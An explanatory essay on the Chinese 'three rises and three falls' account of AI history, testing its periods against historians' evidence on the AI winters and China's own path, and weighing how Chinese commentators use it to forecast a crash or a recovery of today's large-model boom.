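# The Chinese "three rises and three falls" account of AI history and its use in judging today's boom

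## What is the "three rises and three falls" account, and who tells it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or recognizing a face. Money and enthusiasm for the field have come and gone more than once since it got its name in the mid-1950s, and teachers, officials and commentators in China often tell its history as a series of rises and falls. The stock phrase 三起三落 (*sān qǐ sān luò*), "three rises and three falls", fits such a history. People bring up the story to judge the present boom in large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which developers train on very large collections of data. Some listeners conclude that a crash is coming, and others that AI always recovers.

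The phrase is made up of everyday words: 三 (three), 起 (rise or get up) and 落 (fall or drop). Chinese speakers use it for a career with repeated setbacks, above all that of Deng Xiaoping. Rivals in the Communist Party drove Deng from office three times, in the 1930s, in the Cultural Revolution of the late 1960s and again in 1976. He came back each time, the last time to lead the country. The phrase therefore suggests eventual recovery when people use it about Deng, but its literal meaning does not, and its word order puts a fall last. A writer who applies it to AI can mean that the field always recovers or that it always falls again, and readers have to work out which from the context.

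The story is much easier to find in textbooks and official lectures than the exact four-character phrase, which they rarely apply to AI. Some writers count "two rises and two falls", while others count waves or stages. "Rise-and-fall account" is therefore a safer name for the general story of alternating booms and declines.

### The usual periods

Most versions have five periods in common. The dates shift by some years from writer to writer, but these are the familiar ones:

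| Step | Usual dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First rise | 1956 to about 1974 | Dartmouth workshop; first programs that prove theorems and play games |
| First fall | about 1974 to 1980 | First AI winter |
| Second rise | about 1980 to 1987 | Companies buy expert systems |
| Second fall | about 1987 to 1993 | Second AI winter |
| Third rise | from about 2006 or 2012 | Deep learning, then large models |

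The first rise starts with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Participants from mathematics and computer science met for about eight weeks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the workshop proposal. *人工智能故事书* ("AI Storybook"), a popular Chinese introduction published in 2026, highlights two early programs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems by working backwards from the conclusion to statements it had already stored. Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored each position on thirty-odd features and adjusted their weights as it played to improve its game.

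An AI winter, as Wikipedia's *AI winter* defines it, is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI research. The first one has several causes in the *Storybook*. Researchers found that they could not write down enough rules to cover ordinary common sense, and that the number of options a program had to search grew out of control. Famous predictions failed, among them Marvin Minsky's of 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. And the funders lost patience. An American report of 1966 judged machine translation dearer and less accurate than human translators, and in 1973 the Lighthill report, written for the British government, found little of practical value in AI research. (The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was a first winter at all.)

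Expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to narrow problems, brought funding back to AI. The best-known one, XCON, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and chose compatible parts for computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. The *Storybook* reports that it cut configuration errors from as much as 35% to 2% and saved DEC an estimated $25 million to $40 million a year. The second winter came after large rule collections proved hard to maintain and cheap personal computers had, by the late 1980s, ruined the market for the special machines on which many of these systems ran.

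The third rise came with deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, programs that adjust their internal connections by working through examples. In *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* ("On the next decade of artificial intelligence"), Tang Jie (2020), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, dates its start to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2006. Tang adds that the real surge of interest came in 2012, when a network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

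The table has a gap between 1993 and 2006. Few writers call those years a rise or a fall, and the scheme has no third category.

### Counting the falls

The standard story has three rises but only two completed falls, because the third rise is still under way. Anyone who says "three falls" therefore has to identify a third.

One way is to split an earlier decline in two, since the American report on machine translation and the British report on AI came out seven years apart. Another is to count a recent dip, for instance in the quieter years between AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Research on neural networks moved fast in those years, so the dip would have to be in investment or public attention. A third way is to include a fall that has not happened yet.

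A historian can check the first of these claims in the archives, and investment figures would settle the second. The third is a forecast, but the phrase makes it look like a record of past events. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a reader who sees 三起三落 on its own cannot tell whether the last fall has already happened.

Other counts avoid the difficulty, and each has its own implications for the present. "Three rises and two falls" (三起两落) fits the table exactly. It ends at a high point and includes no prediction, although most people will expect the pattern to continue with a fall. "Two rises and two falls" covers only the past, so the present boom could be the start of a third round or of something that doesn't follow the pattern. "Third wave" (第三次浪潮) counts only the rises. Waves break, so the term allows for a decline, but it also allows for a fourth wave, and it draws attention to what each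 boom brought more than to what ended it.

### What Chinese textbooks and lectures say

The wording closest to the stock phrase is in a first-year university textbook, *人工智能导论* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence") by Gou Jin and Ying Hui (2025). One supplementary reading is titled 人工智能的二起二落 ("AI's two rises and two falls"), and the next is on the "third high tide" (第三次高潮). Together, the two readings cover three rises and two falls.

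Gou and Ying blame the first trough on overoptimism and on computers that were far too weak. They draw a general rule from it, "where there is a high tide, there must be a trough" (有高潮，必有低谷), and call this the law by which history develops. The rule implies a third trough, but the section ends with the third high tide and the editors' belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human abilities, will arrive in the near future. They don't explain why the rule would stop applying. They also draw lessons from the first trough, such as realistic goals, less publicity and steady long-term funding. This advice is hard to reconcile with a law that makes troughs inevitable, since it could at most make them shallower.

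The book's editors note that AI searched the internet and wrote the subsection on 1956 to 1970 by itself. That subsection ends with AI entering its first "low period" in the early 1970s, so some students now learn part of the rise-and-fall account from the kind of system the account is meant to help them judge.

The *Storybook*, which is for general readers, describes "two ups and downs" (两次起伏) in the field's first forty years or so, and confines them to the symbolists, a school of research that tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules. It presents the two winters as largely marking the end of that school's golden age. This claim is narrower than Gou and Ying's law, and more useful. If the winters happened because hand-written rules reached their limits, they are weaker evidence about systems that learn from data.

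The most official version is a lecture by Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision who was then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His audience was the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the lecture in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan concedes that scholars describe the history in different ways, and then divides it into six stages:

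- early development, from 1956 to the early 1960s, with the first high point;
- reassessment, from the 1960s to the early 1970s, when one failure after another led to a trough;
- application, from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, with expert systems and a new high point;
- downturn, from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s;
- steady development, from the mid-1990s to 2010;
- boom, from 2011 on.

Tan describes two highs, two lows, a plateau and a boom, which fits the rise-and-fall account, but doesn't count the rises and falls. Tan's labels are also gentler than "rise" and "fall". The first three are 起步发展期, 反思发展期 and 应用发展期, and each contains 发展, "development", so even the years of failure are called "reflective development". *人工智能发展历程*, an explainer from the Chinese cloud-computing provider Tianyi Cloud, repeats the scheme and even the phrase "we divide".

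Tan's view of the falls differs from the textbook's law. He thinks several of the downturns came from unrealistic goals, so sensible planning could in principle prevent the next one. He also tells the legislators that innovation policy should tolerate failure, since without the past "cold winters" AI would have no new spring today. This second point treats a fall as worth enduring for the recovery that follows, which is close to how people use the stock phrase about Deng.

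Tang is the one who counts waves: a first high tide in the 1960s, a "winter" of nearly ten years, a second wave from the late 1970s, steady progress through the 1990s, and a third wave since 2006, this time led by companies. His version has only one winter, and he qualifies it in a footnote, writing that it is hard to say what a real winter is but that people's expectations of AI did fall in those years. In January 2020, he thought the third wave might end without producing machines that reason or explain themselves, and he left that to the next wave. Language models, which grew out of the same deep learning as the third wave, have since learned to do much of the reasoning he had in mind. Whether they belong to the third wave or began a fourth depends on how a wave is defined, and so does any forecast based on the number of waves.

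Some Chinese accounts don't use rises and falls. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of AI"), sort the history by method. Symbolic AI is the first generation and neural networks are the second. The third, which still has to be built, would combine the two. These generations don't match Tang's waves, since deep learning is the third wave but belongs to the second generation.

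These periodizations (divisions of history into named, dated periods) also disagree about when AI was rising and when it was falling. In 1975, the field was in its first winter by the usual dates, but in Tan's scheme it had already left the trough and was climbing towards the success of expert systems. The disagreement is wider for the mid-1990s, when Tan's downturn ends and Gou and Ying's second trough begins, while Tang describes the whole decade as steady progress. This is probably partly because the writers are tracking different things. Expert systems were a research success in the 1970s, some years before companies spent heavily on them, so a history of ideas and a history of budgets will have different turning points. But if informed people can't agree whether a given year belongs to a rise or a fall, the number of falls alone is a weak basis for conclusions.

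### Is the account specifically Chinese?

The story is told outside China too, and Americans were telling it before the second AI winter began. Wikipedia traces the term "AI winter" to a 1984 debate at the yearly conference of the main American AI association. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two researchers who had been through the first winter in the 1970s, warned business people there that enthusiasm was out of control and that disappointment would follow. People therefore used the idea of a cycle to make forecasts from the start. IEEE Spectrum asks whether there is a way out of AI's "boom-and-bust cycle", and in Finland, Aalto University teaches students about "cycles of optimism and disappointment" in *Milestones and AI Cycles*.

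Writers outside China also count three AI booms. Japanese writers commonly call the deep-learning years the "third AI boom" (第三次AIブーム), after one boom in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. The American computer scientist Henry Kautz gave a lecture in 2020 titled "The Third AI Summer". Like Tang's "third wave", both expressions number only the good times and leave open whether another winter follows. 三起三落 also numbers the falls, which commits the speaker to a third one.

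The other local element is how some Chinese authors treat Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Gou and Ying treat it as the symbol of the second fall. They write that Japan gambled 50 billion yen and its best computer talent on the project and lost, while Chinese researchers looked into it, recognized a "strategic trap" and kept to small, steady steps. Their textbook offers no evidence that anyone had laid a trap. It presents the second fall mainly as a Japanese failure that China avoided through caution.

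## Did AI history really run this way?

AI history followed this pattern only in part, and how closely depends on what a historian counts as a fall. A fall can mean that governments cut research grants, that AI companies lost sales, that the public lost interest or that researchers left the field. These don't always happen together. In the 1970s, some grants shrank while the AI community grew quickly, whereas in the late 1980s funding, sales and public interest all declined.

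### The publications behind the first fall

Accounts of the first fall usually rely on two official reports and a book. The earlier report, *Language and Machines* (1966), by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), dealt only with machine translation. American defense, intelligence and science agencies had funded about a decade of work on translating Russian by computer and wanted to know whether to continue. The committee concluded that nobody had yet achieved useful machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody soon would. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and translation with these corrections took slightly longer and cost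 more than ordinary translation. The government also had no shortage of translators.

The committee wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, because some people feared that the report would end that research too.

John Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, though he also thinks people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and a group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975. Machine translation was only one application of computers, and its funding collapsed about eight years before the first winter is usually said to have started.

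The book, *Perceptrons* (1969) by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, criticized a particular method. A perceptron is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the sum is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot recognize certain patterns. The usual example is a perceptron that should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron has to stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. Either input alone has to switch it on, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

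Extra layers remove this limit, but researchers then still needed a way to train them. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. They had lost heavily to another approach to AI, the symbolic school, which took over the field and had Minsky as one of its leaders. The *Perceptrons* episode is therefore little evidence of a decline in AI as a whole.

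Only the Lighthill report judged the whole field. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked on AI, wrote it for Britain's Science Research Council after about two months of reading and correspondence. The council printed it with replies from other scientists in a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, though both had achieved much less than their researchers had hoped. But he thought general work on robots and problem-solving, which was supposed to connect the two, had made the least progress, and he doubted there were good reasons to do it.

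Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows explosively as it has more facts to combine. There are about 3.6 million ways to put ten items in order, but more than two billion billion ways for twenty. Programs that coped with toy problems therefore failed on larger ones. Although many histories blame Lighthill for the first fall, he also spotted the idea behind the second rise. He noted that the successes came from giving a program a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject, and he singled out Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Dendral's co-developer, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, later became the chief promoter of expert systems.

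The Lighthill report was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him an initial steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about costs. Haigh goes further in "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the council wanted a justification for taking money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If he is right, the report is better evidence of a dispute over one laboratory than of a general loss of faith in AI. It still did wide damage. British academics and funders had little confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major national program came only in 1982.

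In the United States, the important change was in military funding. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s on, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For ten to fifteen years it let a few favored laboratories work largely as they liked. Congress then barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the better-known Mansfield Amendment, a similar measure, passed in 1969. Wikipedia also lists DARPA's frustration with a speech-understanding program at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975.

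### Haigh's case against the first winter

Haigh accepts that these cuts happened but argues that they did not amount to a winter, because they affected a few famous laboratories while AI was spreading to many other universities.

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what are supposed to be the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and two years later American researchers founded their own association. Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial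 intelligence" in English-language books stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, during the supposed golden age, and rose steadily through the 1970s.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people were abandoning the field, but they don't measure funding. Joining an interest group is easy, and some members worked in other fields and merely thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh has no yearly totals for grants and calls his counts a first step. The community's near tripling and the loss of funding and freedom among its best-known members can both be true.

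Haigh argues that the gloomier version took hold because people from the elite laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad decade was taken to be the whole field's. He adds that the idea of a 1970s winter owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history, which is a reason not to treat textbook dates as settled.

### How the expert-systems boom collapsed

The second fall is much better documented. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, calls it the real AI winter and traces it to a product that seemed to work. Feigenbaum and his students had built Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections. They separated its reasoning part from its medical rules so that other people could add rules for other subjects. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote down their rules, ran the program on test cases and fixed the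 rules that caused mistakes. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a professional. XCON, which configured DEC's computers, started with 480 rules.

Governments then added money, largely out of fear of Japan. Feigenbaum campaigned hard to present Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat to the American economy. Britain launched the Alvey program, and Europe launched ESPRIT. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Much of this demand came from governments reacting to one another and didn't depend on whether customers were satisfied.

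Start-ups multiplied, and one founder recalled that a new one seemed to form every week. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the favorite programming language of AI researchers. Their advantage could last only while ordinary computers ran Lisp badly. Makers of ordinary computers sold far more machines and could spread the cost of better chips over all of them, so by the late 1980s customers could run the same programs on these cheaper computers.

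The software had a different weakness, which was the expense of maintaining it. Staff had to update the rules whenever the products or procedures they described changed, and work out why a new rule had interfered with an old one. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. That was still worth the expense if the savings the company reported were real, but few other companies had such an expensive problem to solve. Many had bought the software to save on scarce experts, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had driven up.

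Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed academic ideas, went through impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. Yet Oracle, which sells relational databases, became one of the most successful companies in the world, so hype and inexperienced founders can't fully explain what happened to expert systems. Expert systems differed in that most customers couldn't build the skills to use them well.

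Governments withdrew funding at about the same time. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards fast numerical machines. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without the commercial breakthrough its rivals had feared. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a published exchange about AI in Britain, cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline reporting "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American industry.

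Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh therefore describes a two-decade slump, much longer than the period usually given, 1987 to 1993. Grants became harder to get, but Haigh has found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

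### What continued under other names

In 1984, at the same conference debate where Schank and Minsky gave their warning, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the start-ups failed, funding ran out and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects. He called this unlikely, but it is roughly what happened. The renaming makes the winter look deeper than it was. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but called it "business logic", so counting uses of the term "artificial intelligence" misses this work.

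They will also miss some of the most important research of the period. From the 1970s on, a group at IBM worked on speech recognition, which, as Haigh points out, the company didn't think of as AI. Instead of being taught grammar, the group's program learned from a large body of text how often one word follows another, and used those probabilities to choose between words that sound alike. Much of the text was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM extended the approach to translation, with excellent results, reviving the application that ALPAC had written off.

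Neural networks came back mostly through people outside the leading AI departments. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much to adjust each connection. This dealt with the training problem that had remained after *Perceptrons*. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial check-reading machines were using its technology. Tang's "steady progress" in the 1990s is therefore compatible with Haigh's slump, since Tang is describing research and Haigh mainly money and reputation.

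### China's own course

Almost all of this happened in the United States, Britain and Japan. Haigh warns that the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. China is an even clearer exception.

In 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, the Chinese government drew up a twelve-year science plan that treated computing and automation as urgent. Chinese scientists built their first electronic computer in 1958 with Soviet help, but Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, and the Cultural Revolution stopped most research from 1966. *AI in China*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, traced work on computing, automation and AI through the country's largest database of academic papers. Scientific publications fell to their lowest number in 1967, in the middle of what the textbooks call the first rise.

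The setbacks of the following decade came from politics and had little to do with disappointing results. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* describes how Jiang Xinsong, an automation specialist, and two colleagues petitioned for investment in AI and robots. Leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were sympathetic, but political campaigns soon made the subject dangerous. Radical critics called AI "idealist pseudoscience", meaning that it put mind before matter. One magazine rejected the idea that people could manufacture intelligence, arguing that if they could, something more intelligent than humans was bound to appear. Lighthill, by contrast, complained in the same years that AI had achieved too little.

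Growth in China resumed in 1977, after Mao's death, while the standard account still places AI in its first winter. The national science plan of 1978 described machines that would take over some mental work, and in 1979 Jiang attended the international AI conference in Tokyo. Chinese researchers also followed Japan's Fifth Generation project closely. In Cao and colleagues' keyword counts from early Chinese articles on AI, the project and similar computers appear 19 times and expert systems 16 times. These counts are consistent with Gou and Ying's claim that Chinese researchers looked into the project, but they can't show that the researchers saw it as a trap.

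In March 1986, Deng Xiaoping approved what became the 863 Program, with more than 10 billion yuan for advanced technology over 15 years. The money also covered fields such as biotechnology and aerospace, so the total doesn't measure AI spending. Jiang became one of the program's chief scientists in 1987, in charge of automation and "smart robots". Chinese work on intelligent machines was therefore gaining secure state funding just as American companies were cutting theirs. The AI winter abroad had some influence too, since ChinaTalk links the program's separation of robotics from computing to international trends.

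Cao and colleagues' figures stop in 1990, so China's 1990s are much less well documented. The next clear turning point came in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, made AI a national priority with a plan to lead the world in it by 2030. By then the deep-learning boom was well under way, so this is the one period in the standard table in which China clearly followed the same course as the United States.

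Only part of the standard account holds up. AI had one well-documented general collapse, in the late 1980s, a partial decline in the 1970s that historians still dispute, and a revival after about 2012. The usual dates mostly mark when American and British funders changed their minds. In China, politics caused the worst fall, which came earlier.

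## How do Chinese writers use the account to lower or raise expectations?

Chinese writers use AI's past both to cool enthusiasm and to defend it. Written out step by step, the cautious argument is:

1. Earlier AI booms promised more than they could deliver, and each ended in a fall.
2. The present boom also promises more than it can deliver.
3. Therefore, another fall is likely.

The confident argument is:

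1. AI recovered from each earlier fall and came back stronger.
2. The next downturn would be no different.
3. Therefore, it would be temporary, and investment should go on.

The two arguments use the same history but end it at different points. A writer who stops in 1974 or 1990 describes a failed boom, while one who continues to 1980 or 2012 describes a recovery. Both forecasts could be right, since AI could fall and then recover. The disagreement is over what to do now, which depends heavily on how long a fall lasts. Haigh puts the slump after the expert-systems boom at two decades. A government might wait that long, but most investors can't. A recovery also doesn't repay the people who financed the previous boom. Symbolics, which made Lisp workstations, filed for bankruptcy in 1993 and its shareholders got nothing, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) ("We studied 914 AI companies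 and came to a new understanding of bubbles"), a data study on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Investors read company results in the same selective way. When Google's parent, Alphabet, reported its results for the third quarter of 2026, optimists pointed to cloud revenue, which had doubled in a year, and pessimists pointed to free cash flow, which was negative $9.07 billion. In *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026) ("The great AI bubble debate"), the financial commentators at Jinduan (锦缎) write that neither side had made anything up, but that they had chosen different stretches (河段) of the same river.

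### The argument from broken promises

Synced (机器之心), a Chinese AI news outlet, tells the history in a way that supports the cautious argument. Its article *今天，「人工智能」这个学科诞生70年了* (2026) ("The discipline of 'artificial intelligence' turns 70 today") describes a jagged line (锯齿线) of repeated climbs and falls, with "strikingly similar" causes each time.

The promises start with the Dartmouth workshop, whose organizers asked for $13,500 (and received $7,500) to study intelligence with ten people over two months. Synced calls this the first and most famous underestimate in the history of AI. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the perceptron would one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Synced blames the first winter on the gap between the promises made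 for AI and what it could deliver. It adds that this gap would open twice more, which makes three gaps, whereas the usual count is two winters.

A cautious writer needs current examples for the second premise. Synced opens with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in August 2026 that artificial general intelligence had already arrived "for many tasks". Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, makes a forecast that can be checked later. In Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun"), he expects robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, if researchers can give them physical common sense and cut their energy use.

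Such forecasts have a poor record. The Huxiu study collected 239 public predictions and promises about AI that named a target year, and it gives an outcome for 124 of them. Thirteen came true on time, five came true late, 17 partly came true and 89 haven't come true yet. The sample is lopsided, though, because 78 of the 239 came from Elon Musk and 95 of the 239 concern self-driving cars.

If AI promises nearly always run late, in good years and bad, then lateness can't explain why a fall came when it did. Carmakers repeatedly missed deadlines for driverless cars from the late 2010s on, yet no general AI winter followed. The Huxiu study finds only one real winter, in the late 1980s, and concludes that investors have since moved their money between parts of AI rather than out of the field.

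The "strikingly similar" causes are also less similar in detail, since the combinatorial explosion of the 1970s had little to do with the maintenance costs and cheap computers of the 1980s. "It promised more than it delivered" describes both cases, along with almost any other disappointment. To predict a third fall, a writer has to explain what large models can't do and why that would drive away their users or funders.

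### Mei Hong's objections

Mei Hong, a software engineering professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, does name specific weaknesses. A Peking University alumni group collected his public statements in *"我们不能主动让位"* (2026) ("We must not give up our place of our own accord"). At a forum on the ethics of technology in November 2024, he made three complaints:

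- The bubble was too large. AI was still near the top of the hype curve, noise was drowning out reason, and the field needed a period of calm.
- People generalized from single successes without regard to the conditions behind them, and then overpromised.
- Users expected too much and asked for things that AI could hardly provide.

None of these complaints refers to an AI winter. The hype curve (技术成熟度曲线), a chart popularized by the consulting firm Gartner, is applied to all kinds of new technology. Expectations climb to a peak, drop into a trough and then settle at a level the technology can justify. Mei therefore reaches much the same forecast as Synced without using AI's own history, and his curve includes a recovery. But nobody can be sure where the peak is until it has passed. According to the Huxiu study, companies building the most advanced models raised about three times as much money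 in 2025 as in 2024, so November 2024 was not the peak for investment.

Mei's later statements are narrower and easier to test. In April 2025 he said that deep learning was still within the framework of probability and statistics and far from real cognition. At the federation's annual congress that November, he called AI "only one way of processing data". In August 2026, at a data-industry fair in Guiyang, he asked whether it was right to push all use of data towards large models. He said the improvement ordinary Chinese people had noticed most was no longer having to go from office to office for official business. Linking existing records had achieved that without a large model. He also said that smaller models built to recognize particular things often do so better than large ones. This is sensible advice for buyers, and it would still hold if large models kept improving.

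On an optimistic view, Mei thinks, large models might become the third milestone in the history of computing, after the computer and the internet. But he regards a language model as a store of knowledge compressed from existing text. It can combine that knowledge in new ways without understanding what the combinations mean, and human experts have to check whether each one is knowledge or a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). In his view, a language model can't create something from nothing (无中生有) or go beyond what people expect, and he rules out this route to artificial general intelligence. He also thinks these models will very probably reach the limit of their abilities within a few years.

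Others draw the opposite conclusion from the idea of compression. To compress a text well, a program has to find regularities in it, and those regularities may also apply to cases outside the text. Geng Zijie's lecture slides *人工智能的昨天、今天、明天* (2026) ("AI yesterday, today and tomorrow") have the heading "compression is generalization, and generalization is intelligence". Geng also counts "three rises and two falls", which ends the history on a rise.

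The results of 2026 favor Geng's view. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the problem, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In physics, Chandra and colleagues report in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that an OpenAI model got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right. It can't have read the answers anywhere, and it found mistakes in some of the human solutions.

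Mei could reply that a proof only combines known steps of reasoning, and that Alpöge guided the work. But human proofs combine known steps too, and if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years, calling AI's work recombination doesn't show that AI is very limited. Mei's point about checking has held up better. A program such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, but no program can check a medical diagnosis or a policy proposal that way, so people still have to separate knowledge from hallucination in those fields.

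### The argument from recovery

Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. In *透过“AI泡沫”之争,看何为历史必然* (2025) ("Seeing what is historically inevitable through the 'AI bubble' dispute"), an opinion article for the Global Times (环球时报), Li concedes to the pessimists that American AI companies were spending six dollars on capital investment for every dollar of revenue, compared with four in the internet bubble and two in the railway bubble. Li also concedes that suppliers were investing in their own customers. For example, Nvidia bought a stake in the AI company xAI, which then bought Nvidia's chips. Li accepts that a bubble may burst and that this would hurt, but holds that the broad trend of technical progress "cannot be reversed" (不可逆转).

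Li's evidence for recovery is the history of internet companies. Many start-ups failed after the crash of 2000, but Google and Amazon survived and became giants. Li describes an early bubble as capital's vote for the future and calls it useful because it pays for research that might otherwise go unfunded.

Confident writers also give reasons why this rise differs from earlier ones. One is computing power. Synced, though cautious overall, describes the computing power of the 1970s as "roughly zero" compared with today's. Another is data. Havenlon Labs' *AI 真正的进化史* (2026) ("The real evolution of AI") attributes the breakthrough of 2012 to algorithms, data and computing power all crossing a threshold together. The third is customers. Li cites AI chips, old and new, running at full capacity as a sign of "vigorous real demand" (旺盛的真实需求). Jiuwanli's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026) ("Will AI repeat the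 internet bubble?"), a commentary on the news site ifeng, points to "real orders and revenue" (实实在在的订单和收入) and to large companies whose other businesses can pay for AI if returns disappoint.

These differences are real, and the last one matters most for the risk of a collapse, because few expert-systems start-ups had another business to support them. Still, Li reports that 80% of the companies that had adopted AI had yet to see net profits rise. Jiuwanli warns that AI builders have also borrowed through bonds and private credit, so losses could spread from shareholders to lenders.

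The more this boom differs from earlier ones, the weaker the earlier recoveries are as evidence about it. A writer who dismisses the past falls because conditions have changed therefore can't consistently rely on the past recoveries. Li comes close to doing this by warning that simply applying historical experience may be inaccurate and then citing the survivors of 2000. Cautious writers face the same difficulty if they cite the falls but dismiss the recoveries because conditions have changed.

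Even if the technology recovers, that doesn't justify continuing to invest at any price. Havenlon Labs' *AI时代，重看历史上的那些泡沫* (2026) ("Looking again at history's bubbles in the age of AI") uses Britain's railway mania of the 1840s to separate three questions that investors tend to treat as one: whether a technology works, whether a business built on it works, and whether that business's shares are worth their price. Railways changed the world, but many people who bought railway shares lost a lot of money. This is the strongest reply to the confident argument because it rejects the conclusion even while accepting that the technology will recover.

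Yang Wei of the China Europe International Business School uses AI's history to make a better case for steady funding. In *What does the future hold for AI?*, written after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, Yang calls AI more cyclical than other technologies but thinks its biggest breakthroughs often take shape in quiet periods. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, attention faded and venture capital slowed because nobody could see how to make money from a program that played Go. In those years AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, turned to predicting protein structures. Its AlphaFold 2 program appeared in 2020 and predicted the structures of 214 million proteins over the next two years.

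DeepMind could do this because Google had bought it and didn't require it to earn revenue. The episode shows what a patient funder can achieve, but not whether funders will be patient. Yang also thought large models might soon go through a similar cooling-off. Instead, investment rose steeply in 2025, and the first large setback, a fall in share prices, came in mid-2026.
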